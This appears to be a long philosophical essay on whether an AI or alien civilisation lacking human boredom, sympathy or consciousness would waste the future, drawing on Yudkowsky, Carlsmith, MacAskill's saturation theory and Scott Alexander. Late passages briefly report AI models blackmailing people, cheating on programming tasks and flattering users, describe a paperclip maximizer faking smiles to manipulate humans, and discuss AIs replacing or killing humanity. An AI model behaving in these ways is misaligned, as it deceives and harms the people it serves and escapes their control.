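Carlsmith asks why a small difference in values should lead to such a large loss. The closest he has found to a general argument is "extremal Goodhart", the idea that two ways of scoring outcomes may match in ordinary cases but differ completely in extreme ones. It is a version of the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

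Because people get bored, those who enjoy themselves most usually vary what they do. A mind that looked through a thousand ordinary lives and picked the most enjoyable would therefore probably pick a varied one, even if it cared only about enjoyment. But if it could search through every possible arrangement of matter, including people edited so that they never tired of anything, the most enjoyable life might be a single repeated hour, because enjoyment is a good guide to variety only in people who get bored.

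Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the two scores diverge. He also mentions researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference. The mind Yudkowsky describes has no dislike of repetition. A mind with half our dislike might repeat each experience about twice as often before moving on, and the future would still be full of variety.

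Yudkowsky has suggested that slight changes can be disastrous too. He says that if we had an exact description of worthwhile happiness and began altering it at random, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. This is more plausible for changes in what a mind counts as repetition than for changes in how much it dislikes repetition. A mind that hated repetition as much as anyone, but counted a few recoloured pixels as something new, would be satisfied with Yudkowsky's endless Super Mario level. Carlsmith likewise notes in a later essay that a future can avoid repetition without being any better, since neither the digits of pi nor static ever settles into a repeating pattern.

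The later essay also questions whether a powerful mind would pursue its goals so intensely. The replaying mind wants more copies of its favourite hour however many it has. Suppose instead that it got 99% of what it wanted from the first galaxy and only the last 1% from all the others. If it cared even slightly about what other people wanted, enough to outweigh that 1%, it would leave the other galaxies to them and use only one in a billion for its replay.

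Some researchers are also trying to find ways for a very capable system to pursue a goal without pushing it to such extremes. Carlsmith says that people often expect it to help if many minds share control of the future, but he hasn't seen a strong argument that it would. If a thousand minds without boredom divided up the galaxies and each replayed its own favourite hour, the future would contain a thousand repeated hours instead of one, which isn't much better.

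Carlsmith's most awkward point for Yudkowsky is that some of his own friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss. If they still thought so after careful reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them much as he regards the paperclip maker, as people who would destroy nearly everything of value if they had the power. Yudkowsky could reply that they would change their minds if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient assumption that nobody has defended.

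The same reasoning can make almost anyone look dangerous. Two hedonists might have slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each would think the other's ideal universe was a waste. You might even have to distrust your future self, who could read a book and come to value slightly different things. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, which is a reason to doubt that every small difference in values is disastrous.

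### Bliss that never wears off

A hedonist can accept all of this and be pleased that the mind would replay one moment forever. LessWrong defines orgasmium, also called hedonium, as a uniform substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss. Some people think it would be good to fill the universe with it.

Orgasmium is simpler than the replay in *Value is Fragile*, since it involves no friends or discoveries. The hedonist defends both with the same argument. The billionth hour feels exactly like the first, so if the first was good because of how it felt, the billionth must be equally good, and a billion hours are worth a billion times as much as one. One of Yudkowsky's readers saw no reason not to turn into orgasmium once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Another didn't share Yudkowsky's view of the replaying universe.

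Even a hedonist might want to wait before turning everybody into orgasmium. In a later discussion of the idea, one commenter argued that designing the best possible pleasure would take a lot of science, and that once everybody had become orgasmium, nobody would be left to improve it. If another million years of research would make the bliss 1% better, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the universe was going to last more than about a hundred million years. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly against aiming directly at any particular utopia. He says that we don't yet know what the best future is, and that locking in our best guess might make its mistakes permanent.

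These reasons would only delay the repetition, though. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake eater, a patient hedonist would do the research first and then repeat the result forever.

*against against boredom* is about whether we should try to improve our feelings at all. It replies to another writer's suggestion that we might edit boredom out of people once technology could do little more to improve their lives. The reply uses a simple model of an agent whose real success depends on how many future situations it can still reach. The agent feels better when that number rises and worse when it falls, and a fixed amount determines how it feels when the number stays the same.

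Suppose the fixed amount is −2. If the agent gains five new options, it feels +3. If it gains none, it feels −2, which is the model's version of boredom. Changing the fixed amount to +10 would make the agent feel +10 even when it gained no new options, but the change would not give it any more options. The writer concludes that removing boredom would improve people's feelings without improving their situation.

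A hedonist would answer that a situation matters only because of how it makes someone feel. The model can't settle this, because it defines success as having options. It also doesn't show that happier agents would stop growing. The agent would still prefer gaining options to staying as it is, just as Pearce's cheerful clerk would still phone her friend.

The writer who proposed removing boredom accepted that people might grow less, but thought the benefits of growth might eventually become so small that it would be better to spend longer enjoying the greatest possible pleasure. Another commenter objected that you can only tell whether you have reached the highest hill by walking away from it and looking. The first writer replied that people with complete control over their senses wouldn't need to look, because they could make wherever they stood feel as high as possible. This is a good answer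 if a life is only as good as it feels. Anyone who thinks some lives are better than others regardless of how they feel will object that these people would never find out whether a better life was possible.

### Rounds that nobody remembers

If the replay is exact, the mind can't remember earlier rounds, because remembering them would make the next round different. Egan's Peer knew how many table legs he had made, but the reunited friends would think each reunion was their first, so they could never get tired of it.

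It is therefore hard to say who is harmed. A discussion of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *goldfish pool immortality* (2014) considers immortals who keep forgetting their past pleasures. One commenter saw a dilemma. Such a person might have to remember her deepest commitments to be living one continuous life. But if she remembers them, they may bore her after 5,000 years, and if she forgets them, it is unclear whether the life is still hers.

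The replaying mind never tires of its commitments, but its life isn't continuous. It is more like an enormous number of people who each live for an hour than like one person who lives forever. If those people are missing out, it is because their lives are so short. The two friends, for example, never have dinner together after their reunion. A mind that replayed the friends' whole lives would avoid this problem, but it would be just as repetitive.

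An experience can matter even if you later forget it. If a dentist hurt you badly for an hour, erased your memory of it, and then put you through exactly the same hour again, you would still think the second hour harmed you. By the same reasoning, a second hour of joy is worth something even if you have forgotten the first.

Even without boredom, an hour spent replaying the best moment could be worth less than an hour of something new. MacAskill asks whether, given an extraordinarily long life, you would choose to repeat the best possible experience or to have a wide range of wonderful ones. He thinks most of us would choose the range, even if we knew the single experience would never bore us. But we may find it hard to imagine never getting bored, so some of that preference may come from a fear of boredom.

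### What another copy is worth

The replaying mind also runs many copies of its favourite hour at the same time in different places. One could argue that exact copies of an experience are a single experience occurring in several places, so the extra copies add nothing. The entire replay would then be worth no more than one hour, and even a hedonist would have to accept premise 3.

This view has some unpleasant consequences. If someone was already being tortured, torturing an exact copy of them would do no further harm. But if the copy had a slight itch that the original lacked, its suffering would count in full.

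MacAskill is developing a less extreme theory with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, and set out an early draft in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). On this theory, each additional copy of a good experience makes the world better, but by less than the one before. The same is true of very similar experiences.

MacAskill begins by showing why copies come out better on most existing theories. If three different people have lives worth 8, 9 and 10, raising all three lives to 10 would be better for two of them and worse for nobody. On most theories, the result would be as good as three exact copies of the person whose life was worth 10 at the start, because both groups consist of three lives worth 10. The copies must therefore be better than the three people with lives worth 8, 9 and 10. MacAskill thinks this reasoning goes wrong because it is based only on how well off people are,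 and not on how different they are from one another.

He offers several reasons for valuing variety. One is that a universe filled with the best possible moment would leave out every other wonderful moment, including some almost as good, which seems a terrible loss. Another is that the first version of something often has special value. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any of its replicas, and reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. But unlike a replica of the *David*, which has value only for other people, a copy of a happy person is happy whether or not anybody else needs her.

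To make the theory precise, MacAskill imagines all possible kinds of experience laid out like the colours on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own place on the wheel and the area around it, and better experiences add more light. But the brighter a place already is, the less any added light brightens it, and its brightness can never pass a certain limit. The value of the world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

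Forethought's simplest example replaces the wheel with a three-by-three grid of squares. The centre square is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, and the other eight are for everything else. The points from a very good experience are divided equally among its own square and all the squares that touch it, including diagonally. A square that receives *x* points has a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1). One point gives a brightness of 0.5 and three points give 0.75, but the brightness can never reach 1.

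Suppose we can create eight experiences worth 3 points each, or 24 in total. If all eight are copies of one experience that belongs in the middle square of one side, they light up that square and the five that touch it. Each of the six squares receives 4 points and has a brightness of 0.8, so this world is worth 4.8.

Now suppose the eight experiences are all different, with one in each of the outer squares. A corner square has only three neighbours, so an experience there gives 0.75 points to each of four squares. An experience in the middle of a side gives 0.5 points to each of six. The squares then receive these amounts:

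| Square | Points received | Brightness | Number of squares | Total brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1.75 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.55 |
| Middle of a side | 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Centre | 5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |

This world is worth about 6.4, although it contains the same number of points as the world of copies. Adding more copies could never bring the world of copies up to 6.4, because six squares can't have a total brightness above 6. Variety can make up for some lost happiness, but only up to a limit. If the varied experiences were worth only 2 points each, their world would total about 5.6 and still be better than the eight copies. If they were worth only 1 point each, it would total about 4.1 and the eight copies would be better.

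In this example, a single repeated experience can achieve two thirds of the greatest possible value. MacAskill thinks a realistic version would need at least trillions of trillions of squares, and each experience would light up only a tiny fraction of them. A mind that replayed one moment forever would then achieve almost none of the possible value, as Yudkowsky claims.

But the replay could still be worth a lot. MacAskill prefers a version of the theory in which copies count almost in full until there are an enormous number of them. A trillion copies of the reunion might then be worth nearly a trillion times as much as one, and a universe full of them might be much better than the world today. Yudkowsky says that losing a single value could make the future "null". MacAskill's theory supports the weaker claim that the future would be far worse than it could have been.

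### Variety in a life and variety in a world

The variety MacAskill values is also different from the desire Yudkowsky wants to preserve. If a trillion people each replayed a different wonderful moment forever, their experiences would together be highly varied, so the world would be very valuable on MacAskill's theory. Yudkowsky would presumably be appalled, because none of them would ever learn anything new.

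If a trillion copies of one person each lived for thousands of years and never stopped learning, every copy would have all the mid-level novelty that Yudkowsky asks for. MacAskill would still think it a pity that they were all the same.

A commenter on Forethought's newsletter asked whether copying such a life would be so bad if it already included friendship, romance, sport, scholarship and art. Copying it would leave out some good but lopsided lives, such as that of an ascetic who did only one kind of painting, but the commenter wondered whether adding them would just be collecting variations for their own sake. MacAskill can partly accept this. He is inclined to apply his theory to individual experiences rather than whole lives, so a life with a thousand very different experiences lights up a thousand areas of the wheel however often it is copied, while a single repeated moment lights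 up only one.

Another commenter objected that nobody benefits from variety between lives. Turning a world of copies into a varied one would make some people's lives worse without making anyone's better. The commenter quoted Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in, rather than how interesting it is to look at.

MacAskill's best reply is to imagine living every life in the world, one after another. If you would want variety within one very long life, you would presumably want it across all these lives too. But if you remembered the earlier lives, you might prefer variety only because you feared boredom. If you forgot them, each repeated life would feel as fresh as the first, and a hedonist would doubt that you had lost anything.

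The theory has stranger consequences when a kind of experience has become very common. Suppose earlier lives of perfect bliss have already raised the brightness of one place on the wheel to 0.999999, out of a maximum of 1. Even infinitely many more lives of the same kind could add only 0.000001. If nobody had ever eaten an M&M, eating the first one might add 0.001. Another commenter pointed out that it would then be better to give one person an M&M than to give infinitely many people perfect bliss. MacAskill can reply that this would happen only after an astronomical number of near-identical lives, and that our intuitions about such numbers are unreliable. The same reply may also reassure a commenter who worried that he mattered less because he had an identical twin.

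Suffering is harder to deal with. If repeated suffering also counts for less and less, then once a universe contains enough of one kind of torture, adding more hardly makes it worse. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and thinks the trouble his theory has with very bad worlds is the strongest argument against it. If he instead let suffering count in full however often it was repeated, even a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certainty of utopia, which he also finds unacceptable.

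The dentist example makes this worse for him. Most people would say that the second hour of pain was as bad as the first, so they would need to explain why a second hour of joy should be worth less. One possibility is that variety is a good separate from happiness. The billionth reunion would then be worth as much as the first, but a world containing nothing else would still lack variety. A hedonist could agree that the reunions are equally valuable and deny that the lack of variety matters.

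### Repetition and danger

In a discussion of how agents keep their options open, one commenter suggested that the replay seems catastrophic because a mind looping a single experience isn't maintaining its ability to avoid disasters. If an asteroid were heading for the two friends during their reunion, they would do nothing about it. If this is right, human values may be less complicated and fragile than Yudkowsky thinks, because some of them are different ways of staying able to cope with whatever happens.

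If the mind still wants its favourite hour to continue, it has a reason to watch for asteroids. So premise 1 isn't quite true, because the best future by the mind's own values would include something besides the replay, though not necessarily much. The mind could use one galaxy in a thousand for telescopes and defences, and fill the rest with reunions.

The explanation threatens premise 3 more. If we object to the replay only because it looks unsafe, we should stop objecting once we know the mind has dealt with every danger. MacAskill considers the similar idea that variety matters only because it helps people explore and learn. He says he still prefers the varied world after allowing for this, and many people would probably agree.

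That preference is only modest evidence, because a dislike of monotony may be innate, like the fear of heights Byrnes compared it to. If it is, we may still dislike a repetitive universe when told that nothing can threaten it.

Another participant in the discussion about keeping options open wasn't sure whether the explanation simplified human values or only the pressures that produced them. Yudkowsky already separates the two, since he thinks people now want variety for its own sake, whatever made their ancestors restless. We would have to ask whether people would be glad to lose that desire once they were safe, and Carlsmith's friends suggest that some would.

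## Aliens with a different sense of boredom

If some people would happily give up their desire for variety, a species that evolved elsewhere may never have had it. Yudkowsky says that if he had to name the three most important human qualities, he would choose sympathy, boredom and consciousness. By boredom he again means wanting a steady supply of new things to learn. He thinks losing any one of the three would remove most of the future's expected value. If an alien species had independently evolved just these three, he says, we might even want to be friends with it.

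He also calls making such a list "a fool's errand", because human nature is immensely complicated, people don't notice all the small adjustments that shape their moral judgements, and nobody knows how those judgements would change if we lost a single emotion. So the list is only a rough guide. It also contains two independent claims, that a good future needs all three qualities and that having all three might be enough for friendship.

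### What the aliens would find boring

Yudkowsky imagines a civilization in which every alien spends its life playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game anyone has discovered. Machines that feel nothing might do the dull work of looking for a better one. In another civilization, the aliens dislike repetition, but a slightly different shade of pixel is enough to make a level new to them. Other aliens aren't worried about life becoming too simple, so they turn themselves into orgasmium.

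Yudkowsky then imagines aliens who are more easily bored than we are. They might look at one day in one human's life and ignore everyone else.

Suppose a human and these aliens visited a library of a thousand detective novels. The human might find a hundred different plots and lose interest after reading one book of each kind. The aliens who care about shades of pixel would see a thousand different books. The strict aliens might decide that every book has the same plot, in which somebody does something wrong and somebody else finds out, and lose interest after the first one.

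Yudkowsky says the strict aliens' civilization would seem needlessly chaotic to us, because they would drop every game before they got good at it. But they could call us dull for the same reason we call the pixel-watchers dull, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that a neutral judge would side with us.

Two species can both value new insights and still disagree about what is boring, because one of them learns faster. We could defend our standard by saying that a second detective novel teaches the reader something, such as how writers hide clues. But the strict aliens might have worked that out from the first book, in which case the second would teach them nothing new.

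Yudkowsky thinks that if aliens' boredom were close enough to ours, each of their civilizations would be worth visiting. Each new piece of alien art would be unlike anything we had seen, but we could still recognise that it followed rules and was good. He uses two words from the novelist Orson Scott Card to distinguish such aliens from those too different from us. "Ramen" are roughly aliens we can get along with, and "varelse" are aliens with whom there is no point in trying.

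### Aliens without sympathy

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky explains why sympathy comes first on his list. He distinguishes it from empathy, by which he means a way of predicting other people. A brain is too complicated to work out from scratch, as you might a car, but you can use your own as a model because it is much like other people's. To predict how a friend will take bad news, you imagine getting the news yourself. With sympathy, you also hurt when she hurts and smile when she smiles, which gives you a reason to help her.

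Yudkowsky guesses that sympathy began with relatives and spread to allies. Vampire bats give blood to companions that have gone hungry, which requires only an urge to share food. An animal that is glad whenever its friends are glad will help them in many more ways, and can expect more favours in return. He bases part of this account on mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal do the same. Scientists have since disputed how much these cells explain, but predicting another mind is different from sharing its feelings, whatever the role of mirror neurons.

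A machine could predict people by running a separate model of them, without putting itself in their place. A paperclip maximizer that still needed human help would learn what made people cooperative. It might display a smile whenever it made a paperclip, because that put them at ease. Yudkowsky suggests imagining its view of us by thinking of yourself as a tool with levers. Some levers make the tool dispense coins and others make it fire a bullet, so the machine has to learn which to pull.

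Aliens like this could still trade with us. They might sign treaties and keep them for fear of reprisals. But they would never be sad or pleased for us, or for one another.

If these aliens were conscious and loved variety, their planet could still be full of people enjoying brilliant science. Such a place may not have lost most of its value, though Yudkowsky's list implies that it would have. An astronomer's delight in finding a comet is worth something even if none of her colleagues is pleased for her. But the aliens would have no love or friendship, and if one of them found it useful to torture another, only fear of the consequences would stop it.

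A good neighbour may also not need sympathy in Yudkowsky's sense. He considers creatures that want their relatives' desires fulfilled but don't share their feelings. He thinks evolution didn't make us like that because shared feeling was an easier step from the brain we already had, but that doesn't make such creatures impossible. A surgeon can care whether her patient lives without wincing as she cuts. Likewise, an alien could reliably help us without sharing our grief, and it would be a better neighbour than one that grieved with us but didn't help.

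Aliens could be devoted to one another and feel nothing for us. Yudkowsky tentatively thinks people sympathise with strangers by default, but he adds that they also evolved to kill their enemies without a qualm. Aliens might also sympathise too much. In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide*, one species is so distressed by suffering that it wants to rid human beings of pain whether they agree or not. Kind aliens who had never been bored might want to cure us of boredom for the same reason.

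### Discoveries that nobody enjoys

To show what consciousness contributes, Yudkowsky describes in *Value is Fragile* an agent that has every human value except the value we place on experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible, because consciousness still confuses him somewhat. If it is, he thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist.

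In a later discussion, one critic argued that even a paperclip maximizer would have a fascinating career. It would have to solve mathematical problems, invent new technology and perhaps play games to prepare for meeting aliens. The critic predicted that someone could write many books about its life that would be far more interesting than everything written on Earth so far. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't sure anybody would be there to see this, but he was certain nobody would be there to be happy about it.

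The critic replied that the machine would still have something like sight, and signals of progress that worked rather like happiness. Yudkowsky thought the critic was mistaken about the facts and would agree with him if they understood how minds work. He said that people who try to define experience without knowing what it is tend to choose a simple, useful function, such as compressing sensory information. Any capable machine would have that function, but the definition doesn't explain the redness of red.

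Yudkowsky says he has an unpublished theory of consciousness, and another participant fairly complained that he used it to dismiss other people's attempts. But his objection is sound without the theory. A thermostat also registers whether a room is getting closer to the right temperature, and hardly anyone thinks it feels pleased. Still, he hasn't shown that the maximizer would feel nothing. As one of his defenders conceded, if we don't understand what consciousness is or why people have it, we can't be extremely confident that a machine would lack it.

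The same defender suggested that people might be conscious because of a peculiarity in how they evolved to understand one another. If so, sympathy and consciousness might have a common origin, and aliens who predicted each other by separate calculations might have neither.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander also worries that consciousness could disappear from the universe permanently, which he says would feel like a loss, and perhaps a total one. If we are lucky, he thinks, anything intelligent enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are, but we may be unlucky, and only a tiny fraction of the useful ways of processing information may involve any consciousness.

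Consciousness seems to belong on the list most clearly. On most theories of value, nothing can go well or badly for anyone without it, whereas beings without sympathy or boredom may still enjoy something. But a future full of conscious beings could still be terrible, because they might all be in pain.

### Kind aliens who never tire of anything

If boredom is the only quality they lack, the aliens with their favourite video game might be good company. Suppose one of them is playing her ten-millionth game when a human visitor falls and breaks his leg. She winces, fetches a doctor and sits with him until he feels better. She can't see why he wants a different story every evening, but she tells him one because she is glad when he is glad. They would have trouble finding a hobby in common, but plenty of people have friends whose hobbies bore them.

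But if her species controlled the universe, they might leave a few galaxies to creatures that wanted variety, out of sympathy, and fill all the others with more players of the same game. Yudkowsky would think most of the future had been wasted.

This example separates three questions that Yudkowsky tends to treat as one: whether a being is worth creating, whether we could be friends with it, and whether it would make good use of the whole future. The game player could be a good friend, and her happy life may well be worth creating, but Yudkowsky wouldn't want her to decide what happens to the galaxies. Most people feel much the same about dogs. Someone could also have all three qualities on the list and still not be worth creating, if they were certain to spend their life alone and in agony.

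In the essay that followed *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith gives a more detailed example, an imagined group of people in our own society who are kind, honest and cooperative but spend their spare money on paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens, and the richer ones own warehouses. A liberal society would regard this as their own business, as it does collecting stamps or listening to noise music.

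Carlsmith then supposes that these people are also unusually clever and hard-working. They come to own most of the world's wealth without cheating or hurting anyone, and they will eventually turn most of the galaxies into paperclips. Everyone else will still have far more room than today. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but bad in a very different way from a machine killing everyone and taking their property, because it is more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded.

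When Yudkowsky says that a mind has the wrong values, he could mean that it will attack us or that it will waste the galaxies. By his standards, aliens without boredom would certainly waste the galaxies, but never getting bored wouldn't make them likely to attack us.

### What we owe to those who don't get bored

A being can be wronged once it exists, even if we would never have chosen to create it. Henry Molaison could reread the same magazine every day without finding it familiar, and nobody would think that made it all right to hurt him. If the aliens with the video game can suffer, they have an interest in not being tortured. If they have plans, they presumably have an interest in carrying them out, even if they only ever plan to replay the same level.

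Carlsmith argues that a nice person gives some weight to what others want just because they want it. He imagines someone waking up among peaceful aliens who never suffer, are not especially happy, and use everything they have to make paperclips. Carlsmith thinks it would probably be right to leave the aliens mostly alone, even if this person had the power to take over and use the factories for something more fun.

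Yudkowsky is closer to this view than his talk of worthless futures suggests. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer by extremely slow aliens, and accepted that a nice person wouldn't slaughter them to escape. In *Three Worlds Collide*, humans also discover a species that eats its own conscious children, and they look for a way to save the children while preserving the aliens' culture.

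Carlsmith points out, though, that Yudkowsky tends to justify interfering with aliens by giving the aliens victims, such as these children or the animals in alien factory farms. Most people would want to protect the victims whatever they thought about boredom. The paperclip makers are a better test of tolerance because our only objection to them is that they bore us.

Carlsmith is even inclined to respect some agents that may not be conscious. He doubts that we understand consciousness well enough to make so much depend on it. Aliens with their own theory of consciousness might examine our brains, decide that we lacked what they thought mattered, and treat us however they liked. We would want them to be more careful. He would rather consider how sophisticated an agent is and whether we could have cooperated with it in other circumstances, though he says this idea needs much more work.

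On this view, we might owe something to Yudkowsky's discoverer, which has no conscious experience. It's hard to say how it could be harmed if nothing ever felt bad to it. But if there were a one in ten chance that some things did feel bad to it, and it asked us not to take it apart, we would need a good reason to take it apart anyway.

In 2008, at least, Yudkowsky's main advice about AIs that matter morally but have different values was not to create them until we were much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees but worries that we will need another plan. He criticises Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He asks why that AI should consult only humans if conscious AIs already lived among us. The argument that including those AIs would make the future worse by our standards could also justify excluding many people.

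### Whether the list is parochial

It looks suspicious for a human to choose three human qualities as the ones that matter most. Yudkowsky anticipates this in *Value is Fragile*, where he imagines an objector who would be perfectly happy with a galaxy full of agents that were nothing like us but found great value in their own goals.

Yudkowsky says he would welcome a future of strange beings who traded unimaginable goods and whose lives he could never understand. But he thinks we will get that future only if things go right. A paperclip maximizer, unlike some humans, doesn't want the future to contain many kinds of mind. People who are willing to let the future go its own way usually picture odd but delightful aliens. If they would object to a universe of paperclips, they are already judging the future by human values.

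This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have no standard, but it doesn't show that sympathy, boredom and consciousness are the right standard. Yudkowsky's own lists differ. Near the end of *Value is Fragile*, he asks for conscious beings with enjoyable and varied experiences, who are connected to something beyond their own pleasure and who learn, discover and choose freely. That list adds enjoyment and leaves out sympathy. In a more recent interview with Daniel Faggella, he hoped for "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun", which includes sympathy again but mentions fun instead of boredom.

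We should expect these differences between the lists from someone who warned that trying to write a short one was futile. But the differences matter, because the astronomers who care nothing for one another could satisfy the list in *Value is Fragile* and fail the other two.

Besides consciousness, Alexander would like our successors to have individuality, art, science and philosophy. One of his readers thought the art was irrelevant. If these creatures felt joy, the reader said, objecting that it didn't come from art would be like looking down on someone for reading genre novels. Another reader answered that joy is only nature's way of pointing to other things that are going well, such as learning, play and friendship. This reader compared filling the universe with joy alone to responding to a pointing finger by making a quadrillion fingers.

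### Whether machines would inherit these qualities

Alexander was writing about a 2015 quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring human beings to future digital minds. Alexander thinks he could side with either man, depending on what the digital minds were like. He expects a future somewhere between his optimistic and pessimistic stories. In the optimistic one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, and put up monuments to the great robots of the past. In the pessimistic one, a paperclip maximizer with no consciousness destroys every trace of us.

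In a LessWrong essay, a programmer who builds AI agents tried to estimate the chance of a good outcome if AI successors replace us. The programmer gave an 80% chance that the successors would be conscious, 90% that there would be separate individuals, 99% that these would care about one another, 90% that they would get bored in a way we would value, 80% that they wouldn't just tamper with their own reward signals, and 90% that they would keep actively learning. Multiplying these gives 46%, which the programmer lowered to about a third to allow for anything left out. The chance that all six qualities would be missing was four in ten million.

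Readers objected that multiplying the numbers makes sense only if the qualities are independent. The chance of getting all six could be as high as 80% if they tend to occur together, but only 29% if no two are ever missing at once. The chance that all six are missing could be up to 1%. Readers also objected that, according to *Value is Fragile*, losing even one quality might ruin the future, so the important number would be the 54% chance that at least one is missing. One reader added that a paperclip maximizer could be self-aware, keep learning and avoid getting stuck, and still make nothing but paperclips.

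The case for boredom was that text-predicting programs often get caught in loops, so any agent that works well will need a way to break out of them. This is a good reason to expect functional boredom, but Peer's random timer would also break him out of a loop, and Yudkowsky still finds Peer's life horrifying. The case for caring was that AIs that wanted to have fun would want to have it together, and would treat one another well enough to keep everyone playing. But a chess player who cares about his opponent only as an opponent will stop caring when a better one comes along, and Yudkowsky's unsympathetic aliens could also care in this limited way.

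The programmer also gave an example to show how much depends on what the successors are like. In it, a thirty-year pause in AI development brings a 15% chance of a nuclear war from which industry never recovers, and going ahead brings a 10% chance of AIs that kill us and settle the universe themselves. The programmer calls the second outcome an atrocity, but guesses that a future run by AIs fairly like us might be worth 70% as much as our own. On these figures, the pause would lose about 15% of the future's expected value, and going ahead would lose 3%.

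If the AIs were paperclip maximizers, the programmer would choose the pause. But going ahead would then lose 10%, which is still less than 15%, so the programmer must have some other reason for pausing. All the figures are guesses, and people alive now hardly count in the calculation because so many more might live later.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue more directly that AIs trained on human data will have human drives. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They are replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who thought AIs had shown alien drives when models blackmailed people, cheated on programming tasks and flattered users, and when one called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues respond that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and point out that Hitler was a person. They compare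 training an AI to bringing up a child, who will probably come to condemn lending money at interest if everyone around them does.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness tells us little, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. They say that many goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role, and that most of these would lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since she might be planning to poison everyone.

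But we have evidence about the colleague besides the cookies. She has a human brain, and nobody rewarded her thousands of times for seeming generous. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about human drives, people also blackmail one another and can stop sympathising with their enemies. One reader of their essay said that a human who became superintelligent might well be a disaster too, even without alien preferences.

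Learning from human writing could plausibly give an AI some of our sympathy and our dislike of repetition, since people often write about both. Whether it would also make the AI conscious is harder to judge, because a program could learn everything people have written about the taste of coffee without tasting anything.

### Whether intelligence is enough

Some people expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to acquire these qualities, whatever it learned from. Yudkowsky and Soares set out the reasoning behind this view in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. According to this argument, a very intelligent AI would be conscious and would therefore care about pleasure and pain. Because it was intelligent, it would also truly understand the pain of others, so it would care about that too.

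The last step is the easiest to doubt. A con artist's trick may work because he understands exactly how lonely his victim is. If *Sympathetic Minds* is right, the step seems natural to most of us because we understand other people's pain partly by feeling some of it. A machine that used a separate model could understand the pain perfectly without feeling any of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend their argument about curiosity to every human feeling. They argue that another kind of mind could do the same work without the feeling and would have no reason to add it. An AI could in principle have any human quality if its designers knew how to build it in, but they think companies racing to make AIs more intelligent are very unlikely to produce the right qualities by luck.

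Their reply works better for sympathy and boredom than for consciousness, because we can say what sympathy and boredom do and look for another way to do it. Nobody knows what consciousness does, or whether it does anything, so we can't tell whether a machine could do the same thing without it.

Alexander thinks that a mind with almost any goal would also pursue some of the things he values, such as science. But people may make art mainly to impress one another, and music could be an accident of how the human brain developed. If so, an AI built only for one purpose might have neither.

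Alexander would still have an objection even if our successors had everything on his list. He asks us to imagine an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want to fight them if we had some clever way to win. Alexander doesn't think this would be prejudice, any more than it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out.

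One reader suspected that this intuition comes from ordinary wars, in which fighting back discourages the next invader. If the invasion could happen only once and resisting would cause more suffering than it prevented, the reader thought we shouldn't resist. Alexander relies instead on basic rights to life, liberty and property, which people keep even when someone more impressive arrives. He would be most willing to let AIs replace us if they didn't do it by force. But he doesn't expect acceptable successors to appear by default, and he thinks making them would take the same work as making AIs we could trust to decide what happens to humanity.
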